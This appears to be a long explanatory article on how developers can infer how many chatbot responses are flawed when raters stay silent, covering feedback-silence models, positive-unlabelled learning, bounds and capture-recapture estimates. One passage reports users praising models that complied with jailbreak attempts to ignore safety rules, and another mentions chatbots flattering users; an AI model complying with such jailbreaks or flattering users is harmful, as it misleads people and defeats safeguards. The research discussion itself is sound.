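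Suppose the dog can run in four directions. It runs left, and the trainer does nothing. If SABL assumes the punishment-focused habit in the table, the probability that left is correct rises from 25% to about 67%. If it assumes the reward-focused habit, the probability falls to about 5%. If it assumes a balanced habit, the probability stays at 25%, because silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions.

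I-SABL (inferring SABL) estimates the habit as it learns. Once praise and complaints have made it fairly clear which action is right in some situations, the algorithm can use those situations to see whether the trainer tends to be silent after correct actions or after mistakes. It makes a guess at the right actions, calculates how well each combination of μ+ and μ− would explain the feedback so far, and then gives each action a new score:

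score = α × (praises − complaints) + β × silences

The weight α is positive when trainers judge correctly more than half the time. The weight β is the average logarithm of the ratio P(silence | correct action) / P(silence | wrong action), with more weight given to the trainer habits that better fit the feedback. β is therefore positive for a trainer who mainly complains, negative for one who mainly praises, and close to zero for a balanced trainer. The algorithm picks the highest-scoring action in each situation and repeats until its choices stop changing.

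In a study where most volunteers had trained dogs, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which was set to assume a balanced habit and so ignored silence. Loftin and colleagues also tried a larger task with simulated trainers. When the trainer mostly praised, I-SABL needed an average of 69 steps to identify the task, and SABL needed 153 when it ignored silence. When SABL assumed that this trainer mostly criticized, it took silence as approval and failed to learn the task in most runs. A developer who counts silence as approval could make the same mistake. The simulated trainers behaved exactly as the model assumes, so I-SABL's advantage could be smaller with real people.

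I-SABL can learn a trainer's habit only because explicit feedback reveals some of the right answers. To learn raters' habits in a similar way, a developer would need some responses whose quality is already known.

Habits can also change. In the first volunteer study, trainers' habits changed between the first and second halves of the session about 15% of the time, most often because they had begun to punish mistakes they would have ignored earlier. One participant deliberately let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task. The model doesn't allow for such changes. Raters could plausibly become stricter too as a chatbot improves, and their silence would then mean something different even if the form and guidelines stayed the same.

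### Missed mistakes and habits together

The model uses a single error probability, ε, for false alarms and missed mistakes, although raters may miss mistakes much more often than they object to good work. If the earlier trainer with μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1 still misjudges 5% of correct actions but misses half of all wrong ones, silence follows a wrong action with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, up from 0.14. It still follows a correct action with probability 0.86, so silence is now only about 1.7 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, down from 6.1 times. If 20% of actions are wrong, the share of wrong actions among the silent ones rises from 3.9% to 12.7%, even though the trainer reports the same share of the mistakes they notice.

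The difference grows when an algorithm counts repeated silences. SABL treats each one as separate evidence, so with the original numbers, three silences after the same action multiply the odds that it is correct by about 230. With a trainer who misses half of all mistakes, the right multiplier is about 5. If the trainer overlooks the same mistake every time, the second and third silences add no evidence.

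Loftin and colleagues estimated ε at 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 for one group of paid workers, but they could use only actions that drew explicit feedback. When a trainer who seldom praises misses a mistake, they usually give no feedback, so the estimates leave out most of these misses. The task also made mistakes easy to see, because the dog ran the wrong way. Neither estimate is a good guide to how often a rater misses a subtle factual error.

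### Telling people what their silence will mean

A developer could try to influence how people give feedback by telling them in advance how the system will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues did this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man. The game paused after each move, and the volunteers could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither. On average, they pressed neither key 30% of the time.

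After a practice session, the researchers split the teachers into two groups of 13. Everyone first judged videos of two game boards under open-ended instructions that gave silence no particular meaning. Each group then received its own new instructions:

- Silence counts as good: the teachers heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake. They were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better, stay silent when it did reasonably well, and press "correct" only when sure it had made the best move.
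- Silence counts as bad: the teachers heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. They were to press "correct" when it did reasonably well, stay silent when it did not do very well, and press "bad" only when sure it had made a serious mistake.

Both groups then judged mirror images of the same videos, so the researchers could compare judgements of the same moves without showing anyone a video they would easily recognise.

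Cederborg and colleagues measured how useful the judgements were by using them to guide a program that also learned from the game's points, then averaging its score over 1,000 games. For comparison, they ran the program with no teacher and with a simulated teacher that approved only the moves of one winning strategy.

| Source of the judgements | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
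| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence counts as good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence counts as bad | 459 | 410 |

People given open-ended instructions taught better than the simulated teacher, perhaps because they accepted several ways of winning. Telling people that silence would count as good lowered the average score by 15 points on one board and 42 on the other, while telling them it would count as bad made little difference.

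These scores seem to come from the key presses alone, without interpreting silence. If so, the scores may have dropped only because people who could approve a move by doing nothing pressed "correct" less often, which left the program with less to learn from. With 13 people in each group, a few unusual teachers could also have affected the result. The published margins of error come from repeated training runs with each teacher's judgements, so they probably understate this uncertainty.

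Separately, the researchers took the judgements made under open-ended instructions and tried counting the silent moves as good and as bad. Counting them as good improved the program's learning on both boards. Even when the teachers had been told that silence would count as bad, counting it as good worked better than counting it as bad. This contradicts the survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, which describes the agent as having to interpret silence the way the teachers had been told it would.

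People may tend to mean approval when they say nothing, as Cederborg and colleagues suggest. But the researchers also tried marking every move in the videos good, and then every move bad, without any human judgement, and marking them all good worked significantly better. The moves in the videos were better than random ones, so a program that preferred them to moves it had never seen was likely to improve. In terms of the formula for a flaw given silence, a low flaw rate could explain the benefit of counting silence as good, even if the teachers were no more likely to be silent after good moves than after bad ones. A better test would check whether the moves that teachers were silent about were better than the average move in the videos.

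### Complaints outside the feedback button

Chatbot users usually get no instructions about silence, and many of their complaints come in the next message. Earlier researchers labelled only messages that contained feedback, so they couldn't measure how often users continued without giving any. Liu and colleagues built on that work by labelling the conversations in full, which makes this measurable. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86.

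Full labelling also turned up feedback that the earlier labels had missed. In almost the same set of LMSYS conversations, the earlier researchers had marked 20 third messages and 10 fourth messages as feedback, while Liu and colleagues marked 26 and 13. Some of the difference may come from disagreement about what counts as feedback. The same language-model detector caught 69% of the feedback in the earlier labels but only 36% in the full set. A developer who tests a detector only on obvious complaints will therefore tend to overestimate how many complaints it catches.

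These numbers suggest that users who continue a conversation often report problems, but they can't be used to estimate a reporting rate for users in general. Earlier researchers had already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations, and every conversation in both samples had at least two user messages, so people who left after one answer are missing. Some of them had presumably got what they wanted, and others had given up.

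A user may also not want to report a flaw because they asked for it. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic, by an automatic measure, than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. Many of the praised LMSYS exchanges were attempts to get the model to ignore its safety rules (jailbreaking). These users may know that an answer is dangerous, but they probably almost never report it. A developer can't tell from their silence whether the answer was safe, and needs someone else to judge it.

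### When "good enough" draws no complaint

Raters may also stay silent about a flaw because they think the response is good enough. Some methods for training robots under human supervision account for this. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues had a person watch a small self-driving car and take over when it drove badly. Their algorithm assumes that the car's driving is good enough whenever the person leaves it alone, but not that it is the best possible, since the person might have steered differently.

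People often take over only after the trouble has begun, so the algorithm counts the last stretch before a takeover, about three metres of driving in this experiment, as bad instead of treating silence there as approval. A developer might similarly be cautious about unmarked chatbot answers just before a complaint, since the user may be objecting to a problem that began earlier.

Spencer and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that learned only from the moments when the person was driving. The other algorithm needed fewer examples of human driving (223 against 311) to get round a corner without crashing. But its steering was about 60% jerkier, probably because its examples mostly showed the person rescuing the car from trouble. Counting stretches without intervention as acceptable gave Spencer and colleagues' algorithm examples of ordinary, smooth driving. This worked with one person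 who was told to intervene as consistently as possible, and the researchers caution that the method still requires an alert supervisor.

They also simulated supervisors with different standards. One who almost never intervened gave the car so little correction that it failed to learn. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. If interventions are rare or not very informative, many ways of behaving are consistent with them, including many poor ones. The paper proposes using an existing policy together with the interventions to choose among these. For annotation, this means a tolerant rater's silence rules out only the flaws the rater would have bothered to report.

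Spencer and colleagues assume that a supervisor steps in as soon as the driving stops being good enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also take account of the effort of stepping in. In their model, a person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes with probability:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

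Here c is the burden of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes about 84%, and −1 becomes about 16%.

The same formula can illustrate why an annotator might not report a minor flaw. Suppose a serious flaw makes a response 3 units worse, a minor flaw makes it 1 unit worse, and reporting either one takes 2 units of effort. The annotator then reports 84% of the serious flaws they notice and 16% of the minor ones. If the developer adds a compulsory comment box that raises the effort to 3 units, the rates fall to 50% and about 2%. The units are invented, but the example shows how a little extra effort can almost eliminate complaints about minor flaws while leaving many about serious ones.

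Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their model on ten people supervising a robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole. The participants intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted these interventions better than a standard neural network did, and better than always predicting no intervention. The model doesn't account for people who see a problem but wait to find out whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do, but someone who trusts a robot too much would leave it alone even when it was about to fail.

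People who intervene may be reacting to obvious signs of trouble. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who supervised a simulated robot tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only about 52–70% of corrections. A chatbot that gives a fluent wrong answer shows no similar sign, so its users might well complain less often than these supervisors intervened.

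### What instructions and forms can change

A form can make silence less ambiguous by requiring raters to mark each important kind of flaw as "error found", "checked, no error found" or "not checked". Developers could then set aside responses that nobody checked instead of counting them as approved. A rater who noticed an error would also have to report it or lie, and most people are probably less willing to lie than to leave a box empty.

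Requiring raters to say whether they found an error mainly increases the share of noticed flaws that they report, so its benefit depends on how many flaws they notice. Suppose 20% of responses are flawed, raters notice 60% of the flaws and report half of those, and the false complaint rate is 2%. About 15.2% of the responses without a complaint are then flawed. If requiring an answer raises the reporting rate to 90%, that share falls to 10.5%. Even if raters reported every flaw they noticed, it would still be 9.3%, because raters who looked and missed an error can honestly answer "checked, no error found".

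The design of the form can also discourage complaints. If "error found" opens a comment box and "no error found" takes one click, raters who are short of time have a reason to choose the second. The developer could make complaints quicker, for instance by letting raters highlight a passage without explaining the problem, or could add a little work to both answers, such as naming the source used to check a factual claim.

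Developers can deal with raters' different standards by telling them which flaws to report even if the response is good enough overall. They can also tell raters what a blank will mean, if the form still allows one. Scores dropped when Cederborg and colleagues told teachers that silence would count as good, which is a reason to try such wording on a small group first. Developers should also check whether raters use the new options as intended, because people in a hurry can tick "checked, no error found" on every response without reading it.

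## The assumptions that make silence informative

A better form can make a blank less ambiguous, but the same complaint rate is still consistent with very different flaw rates. This is true even without false complaints, because the complaint rate is then πd, the flaw rate times the chance that a rater reports a flaw, and we can't estimate either factor separately from the log.

Suppose raters complain about 8% of responses. All four rows of this table fit that figure equally well.

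| Flaw rate π | Sensitivity d | Complaint rate πd | Share of silent responses that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 8% | 2.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 8% | 13.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 8% | 78.3% |

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it predict exactly the same data. Another million ratings would measure the 8% more precisely, but all four rows would still fit.

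*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that a complaint log alone can be an unreliable guide to whether silent responses are good. Suppose a developer must either accept the silent responses as good or have someone check them first. Accepting them is right if 2.2% are flawed, and checking is right if 78.3% are. Any rule that uses only the complaint log accepts them with the same probability in both cases, because the logs look the same. The rule's probabilities of being right in the two cases therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one case. The proof assumes that both cases remain possible. A developer can rule one out with an experiment, a reliable statement from the raters, or a justified assumption about how they report flaws.

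### Three assumptions about reporting

Most work on such assumptions comes from positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which trains a classifier from items known to belong to one class and items whose class is unknown. The known class is called positive, so in complaint data the "positive" responses are the flawed ones. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the field. One of its examples is medical records, which list diagnosed diseases but usually not the diseases a patient doesn't have. A record that doesn't mention diabetes may belong to someone without diabetes or to someone whose diabetes is undiagnosed.

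The strongest of the three assumptions, selected completely at random (SCAR), is that every flawed response has the same chance of being reported, whatever its features. Suppose a project assigns each response to one randomly chosen rater, and 30% of its raters tick "wrong language" whenever it applies, while the rest never do. Anyone can see that an answer is in Spanish instead of English, so each wrong-language answer has a 30% chance of a complaint and SCAR holds. It fails for factual errors if raters catch a wrong date in the first sentence more often than one in the ninth paragraph.

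Selected at random (SAR) is a weaker assumption, under which the chance of a report may vary, but only with features the developer has recorded. The propensity of a flawed response is the chance that raters will report it, given its features. If raters report half of the errors in short answers and a fifth of those in long ones, SAR holds as long as the log includes length and nothing else affects reporting. Bekker and Davis give the example of advertisements, where clicks depend on an advertisement's position on the page as well as on people's interest.

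SAR fails when reporting also depends on something nobody recorded, such as how serious the error is. Suppose 100 long answers contain errors, 10 dangerous and 90 minor, and raters report 90% of the dangerous errors and 10% of the minor ones. They file 9 + 9 = 18 complaints, so the average propensity for long answers is 18%. Dividing by this average gives the right number of flawed answers in these data, since 18/0.18 = 100. But if an update removes the dangerous errors, complaints fall to 9, and a developer who still divides by 0.18 will conclude that 50 flawed answers remain when there are 90. The original complaints also overrepresent dangerous errors, which account for half of the complaints but a tenth of the errors.

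Statisticians make similar distinctions about gaps in any dataset. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains Rubin's categories. Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of a gap. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on recorded information, and missing not at random if it also depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself.

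Bekker and Davis distinguish SCAR from the similar-sounding "missing completely at random". In complaint data, the missing value is whether a response is flawed. If there are no false complaints, complaints identify some of the flawed responses, but nothing identifies the sound ones. Whether the value is missing therefore depends on the value itself, even under SCAR, and the gaps are random only among the flawed responses. Analysts can often drop incomplete records when data are missing completely at random, but doing that here would leave only flawed responses.

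### What SCAR makes possible

If SCAR holds, a developer can rank responses by risk without knowing the sensitivity. Write x for the recorded features of a response, such as its topic and length. With no false complaints, a response draws a complaint only if it is flawed and someone reports it, so:

P(complaint given x) = P(flaw given x) × P(complaint given flaw and x) = d · P(flaw given x)

The second step uses SCAR to replace the last probability with a constant. Elkan and Noto published this result in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). A classifier trained to predict complaints, with every silent response labelled "no complaint", therefore ranks responses correctly by risk, although its probabilities are all too low by the same factor.

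Suppose raters complain about 2% of coding answers, 4% of travel answers and 10% of legal answers. Under SCAR, legal answers are five times as likely to be flawed as coding answers, whatever d is. The developer also learns that d is at least 0.10, because a lower value would require more than 100% of legal answers to be flawed. But every legal answer is flawed if d = 0.10, and only one in five is if d = 0.5.

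One group of responses known to be flawed is enough to estimate d. The developer could ask the model about official documents that don't exist and collect the answers that describe them anyway. If raters complain about 25% of these answers, then d is 0.25, and the flaw rates for coding, travel and legal answers are 8%, 16% and 40%. Bekker and Davis call such a group an anchor set. The calculation still depends on SCAR. If invented documents are harder to spot than other flaws, 0.25 is too low for the other flaws. The developer could also estimate d through audits or repeated ratings.

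In principle, a developer doesn't need an identified group. Irreducibility, the weakest condition in Bekker and Davis's list, means that some kinds of response are flawed with a probability arbitrarily close to 100%, so the highest complaint rate for any kind of response is arbitrarily close to d. In practice, the highest of many estimated rates is often too high by chance, so Elkan and Noto prefer to average the classifier's predictions over responses that drew a complaint. They tested this on artificial data with 500 positive points, a fifth of them labelled, and 1,000 negative ones. Using 20 labelled points, they estimated the labelled share of positives at 0.193, close to the true 0.2.

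Their average requires more than SCAR, though. It equals d multiplied by the average probability, judged from features alone, that the responses that drew complaints are flawed. The average therefore equals d only if the features of these responses make it certain that they are flawed. Bekker and Davis list the method under separable classes, the strongest condition of all, in which flawed and sound items never have the same features.

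Chatbot answers probably don't meet this condition, because a classifier without the relevant facts may be unable to distinguish a false answer from a true one. Suppose d is 0.5, and the responses that drew complaints have features that make a flaw 40% likely on average. The method then estimates d at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With a complaint rate of 8%, the developer would calculate a flaw rate of 8% / 0.2 = 40%, when the true rate is 8% / 0.5 = 16%.

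False complaints add one more unknown. If sound responses also draw complaints at a constant rate f, the equation becomes:

P(complaint given x) = f + (d − f) · P(flaw given x)

The ranking is still correct as long as d is greater than f. To set the scale, the developer now also needs a group of responses known to be sound, whose complaint rate gives f.

### When some flaws are more likely to be reported

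Under SAR, the constant d gives way to a propensity that varies with the features, written e(x):

P(complaint given x) = e(x) · P(flaw given x)

The developer observes the left side but neither factor on the right. The problem with the 8% complaint rate applies separately to each kind of response, so even the ranking can be wrong. This could happen if raters miss more flaws in some kinds of response than in others, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where crowd workers caught fewer factual errors in assertive answers. If 40% of assertive answers are flawed and raters report a tenth of those flaws, the complaint rate is 4%. If 20% of hesitant answers are flawed and raters report half of those flaws, the complaint rate is 10%. Judged by complaints, hesitant answers would look two and a half times as risky as assertive ones, even though they are flawed half as often.

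Some special cases of SAR rule this out. One is the probabilistic gap assumption, under which flaws are easier to report in the kinds of response more likely to have them. Both factors in the equation then rise together, so complaint rates rank responses correctly. The assumption is reasonable for flaws that are obvious when they occur, such as garbled text, but it fails for the assertive answers above. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) lists other ways to make SAR workable, such as knowing the flaw rate in advance, and proposes a statistical test of SCAR.

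A developer can also look for a feature that affects reporting but not quality, or create one by experiment. Suppose the site shows a random half of its users a one-click complaint button, and the other half a button that opens a compulsory comment box. The two groups get equally good answers, so any difference in complaints comes from the buttons. If users complain about 8% of answers with the one-click button and 4% with the comment box, and none of the complaints are false, the comment box halves the sensitivity. Sensitivity can't exceed 1 with the one-click button, so it can't exceed 0.5 with the comment box, which means that users with the comment box left at least half of the flaws unreported.

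This is useful to know, but it doesn't reveal the flaw rate. A flaw rate of 8% with sensitivities of 1 and 0.5 fits the experiment, and so does a flaw rate of 80% with sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.05. To get further, the developer needs an assumption about the other features too. If the button affects only reporting and the topic affects only quality, then:

P(complaint given topic and button) = e(button) · P(flaw given topic)

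The developer can now rank topics by comparing complaint rates for the same button, and one group of responses known to be flawed sets the scale for every topic. This is almost as good as SCAR. The comparison fails if raters know more about travel than about law, because reporting then depends on the topic as well as the button.

Several methods rely on restrictions like these. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process*, Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020) prove that an analyst can recover both the reporting process and the classifier without SCAR, given certain constraints on how the data arise. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) examines which assumptions are necessary when the labelling process is unknown. It reports that when propensities vary, a method that estimates them predicts better than one that assumes SCAR.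 According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for such data must either estimate propensities or make overly restrictive assumptions about the labelling process.

### Flaws that nobody reports

None of these methods can account for a kind of flaw with zero propensity, meaning that raters never report it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses have formatting errors and another 150 cite invented sources. Raters report 40% of the formatting errors and none of the invented sources, so they file 80 complaints. If a developer has measured a sensitivity of 0.4 on formatting errors and assumes SCAR, they will divide 80 by 0.4 and estimate 200 flaws in total. They will then conclude that 120 of the 920 responses without complaints (13%) are flawed, when 270 (29%) actually are.

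If the model started to invent twice as many sources, there would still be 80 complaints. Collecting more complaints from these raters wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would weighting the complaints differently. Weighting uses each reported flaw to represent several similar unreported ones. Each formatting complaint here represents 2.5 formatting errors, but invented sources have no complaints to weight. A developer can find a blind spot shared by the whole pool of raters only by using evidence other than their complaints.

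Propensities close to zero cause a milder form of the same problem. If raters report one in every 500 invented sources, each complaint has to represent 500 flaws, so an estimate based on two or three complaints is little better than a guess.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

A developer who doubts all these assumptions can still calculate a range of possible values. The economist Charles Manski is well known for this approach, which starts with the range the data alone imply and narrows it only with assumptions the analyst is willing to defend.

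With a complaint rate of 8% and no false complaints, the flaw rate is between 8% and 100%. Suppose the developer is confident that the sensitivity d, the share of flawed responses that get a complaint, is at least 0.4. The flaw rate is the complaint rate divided by d, so it is at most 0.08/0.4 = 20%. This means at most 20 − 8 = 12% of all responses are flawed but get no complaint. Since 92% of responses get no complaint, at most 12/92 = 13% of those are flawed. If the developer is also confident that raters miss or ignore at least 30% of flaws, d is between 0.4 and 0.7, and between 3.7% and 13% of the responses without complaints are flawed.

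The upper limits remain valid if some complaints are false. With f = 0.02 and d = 0.4, the flaw rate would be (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.4 − 0.02), or about 16%, below 20%. Ignoring false complaints is therefore cautious when the concern is hidden flaws, but it can make the lower limit too high.

These bounds don't require SCAR, because d can be an average over flaws that raters report at very different rates. But the average has to cover all flaws, including kinds nobody has thought of. In the example with invented sources, the sensitivity was 0.4 for formatting errors but 80/350, or 0.23, across all 350 flaws. Using 0.4 for d gave a maximum flaw rate of 20%, when the actual rate was 35%.

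A cautious developer can widen the range to allow for this. If up to a quarter of flaws may be of kinds that raters never report, and raters report at least 40% of the others, then they report at least 30% of all flaws on average. The flaw rate is then at most 27%, and at most 20% of responses without complaints are flawed. The quarter is a judgement, but readers can substitute their own figure.

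Economists have found a similar result for data on people's choices. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) considers an analyst who doesn't know why people faced the options they chose from. Any pattern of choices could then come from some population of rational people. The analyst therefore can't test whether people are rational, but if they are, the data still limit what they would choose from other options.

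### Preferences and errors

The difficulty with complaints is one case of a general problem in inferring what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

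Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out such explanations, even if they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. "This person wants nothing and just behaves this way" needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is among the simplest explanations available. They also argue that a sensible account of someone's wants and biases has to contain a lot of extra detail. This is the weaker part of their case, because they support it with informal arguments and call it a conjecture.

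Another of their results doesn't depend on it. If we reverse everything a person wants and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same, and the new explanation is almost as simple as the old one. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob, and two explanations fit her call. She may want to win money and think her cards put her ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he is ahead.

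Complaint data allow the same reversal. If we swap "flawed" and "sound" throughout, replacing π with 1 − π and exchanging the values of d and f, the complaint rate πd + (1 − π)f stays the same. An 8% complaint rate fits a model with flaws in 10% of its responses and raters who report 80% of them. It also fits a model with flaws in 90% of its responses and raters who never report a flaw but complain about 80% of the good answers. The second account is absurd because we believe people complain more about bad answers than about good ones, but that belief doesn't come from the log. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

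The assumption that d is greater than f is very modest. The usual reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that modest assumptions may be enough, and they say they hope so too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some agents had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and some also acted partly at random. The researchers assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent was close to optimal or that they knew what it wanted in some of the tasks.

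Each method's score was the true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. A method that learned the agent's planning and rewards together averaged 86.4% when it started from a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, and 2.6% without that starting point. A method given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks averaged 89.5%. Assuming that every agent was optimal gave 67.0%.

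The gap between 86.4% and 2.6% is good evidence that a rough assumption can help a lot. It is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers programmed the agents' biases and most of the agents were fairly competent. Shah and colleagues also found that the neural network they used as a planner was inaccurate enough to cancel much of the benefit. With an exact model of an optimal agent, they recovered 98.1% of the reward.

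A model can fit the data perfectly even when one of its assumptions is wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about economic models, where researchers often assume they know the reward for one action in every situation. If that assumption is false, the model can still reproduce people's behaviour exactly, but the rewards it gives will be wrong and its predictions for new circumstances may fail. Likewise, a developer who assumes d = 0.8 when it is really 0.1 will still reproduce the 8% complaint rate, so the fit won't reveal the error.

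The review also describes research on professional tennis players. Researchers can reasonably assume that the players want to win, which lets them infer what the players believe about their serves. Complaint data allow a similar inference when someone can check quality independently. For example, a librarian can check whether a cited book exists without asking the raters. The developer can then see how often raters complain about answers that cite invented books, which is like knowing what Shah and colleagues' agents want in some tasks. For flaws of this kind, the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann applies well, and complaint data are easier to work with than preferences in general.

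The assumption that people plan the same way across similar tasks applies less well to complaint data, where it would mean that raters overlook different flaws at the same rate. This is the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption. Raters miss more flaws when answers are assertive, and people miss a target more often when it is rare. How often raters catch invented books may therefore be a poor guide to how often they catch faulty legal reasoning, and the developer would need checked examples of both. A model of what each rater could observe could help explain some of the differences, but it would add its own assumptions.

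The reply is weakest where people disagree about what counts as a flaw. If users don't complain when a chatbot flatters them, they may have missed the flattery, or noticed and enjoyed it. An expert can count the flattering answers but can't tell from the count which is true. The developer has to decide whether flattery is a flaw before π or d has any meaning for it.

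## How to measure the flaws that go unreported

A developer can narrow these ranges by measuring sensitivity, the share of flaws that raters report. The developer can have a second rater check the same responses, have several raters judge each one, plant flaws and count how many draw complaints, or have an expert check some of the responses that drew none. Adding raters is often the easiest option, but it doesn't reveal flaws that all the raters miss.

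### Two raters and the overlap between them

Suppose two raters check the same batch of responses without consulting each other. One finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The first rater therefore found half of the second rater's 24 flaws. If the first rater is equally good at finding all the other flaws, their 30 flaws are half of a total of 60. By the same reasoning, the second rater found 12 of the first rater's 30 flaws, a sensitivity of 40%, which also gives a total of 24/0.4 = 60. The two lists contain 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so both raters missed the other 18.

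With n₁ and n₂ for the two counts and m for the flaws in common, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the capture-recapture method, which biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted it in 1992 for inspections, in which several people read a document or program to look for faults. An estimate of the faults they missed helps a team decide whether to inspect the document again.

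With so few flaws, the estimate is rough. Even if the raters miss flaws independently, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 49 to 90 flaws. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting such an interval instead of the estimate alone.

The developer also needs a rule for deciding when two raters have found the same flaw. In *Real-World Summarization*, one set of human error marks covered 38% of the other if the marks only had to overlap, and 22% if the error types also had to match. If the first set caught the same share of all errors, its 154 marks imply a total of about 400 errors under the looser rule and about 690 under the stricter one.

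False complaints push the estimate up, because two raters seldom make the same one. If each rater in the first example had also listed six problems that weren't there, the estimate would have been 36 × 30 / 12 = 90. Somebody should therefore check the complaints before counting the overlap.

When raters tend to miss the same flaws, the estimate is too low. Suppose a batch contains 50 obvious flaws, which each rater has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each rater finds 40 + 5 = 45 flaws, and the two lists share 32 + 0.5 = 32.5. The formula then gives about 62 flaws instead of 100, and a sensitivity of 72% instead of 45%. Neither rater influenced the other, but most of the flaws one finds are obvious ones that the other is also likely to find, so the overlap overstates the share of all flaws that each rater catches.

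Software engineers have found this bias too. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the remaining faults. They propose correcting the estimate using experience from earlier inspections. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method on real inspection data and found none accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a student course, found that the estimates were too low after one inspection but too high after two.

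More elaborate versions let flaws differ in how easy they are to find, raters differ in skill, or both. They use the number of flaws that only one rater found. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example in which six samples of bug reports contained 12 different bugs in total. Seven of these bugs appeared in only one sample, and the model predicted 24 bugs overall. If most of the bugs had appeared in several samples, there would have been less reason to expect new ones.

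*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates how often users will meet a defect that nobody has discovered yet. The estimate is the number of defects seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters recorded. In simulations, it was slightly too high on average, which is safer than being too low. With 25 encounters, it averaged 29.3%, compared with a true figure of 27.7%. However, it doesn't cover defects that all users overlook, because those never appear in a complaint log.

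### Several raters and no answer key

With three or more raters per response, a developer can estimate false complaints as well as missed flaws. The usual tool is a latent-class model, which treats "flawed" and "sound" as classes that nobody observes directly and infers them from the pattern of complaints. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. They fitted it with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, whose steps *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) sets out for a pair of AI classifiers. For complaints, they are:

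1. Guess the flaw rate π, and each rater's sensitivity d and false complaint rate f.
2. For each response, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it is flawed, given who complained and who stayed silent.
3. Treat these probabilities as fractions of a flawed response, and use them to estimate π and every rater's d and f again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates are π = 0.2, d = 0.6 and f = 0.05 for each of three raters, and only one of them complains about a response. The probability of this pattern is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 if the response is flawed and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 if it is sound. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives a probability of about 35% that the response is flawed, so step 3 counts it as 0.35 of a flawed response. If these fractions add up to 180 over all the responses, and to 117 over the responses a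 given rater complained about, that rater's new sensitivity is 117/180 = 0.65.

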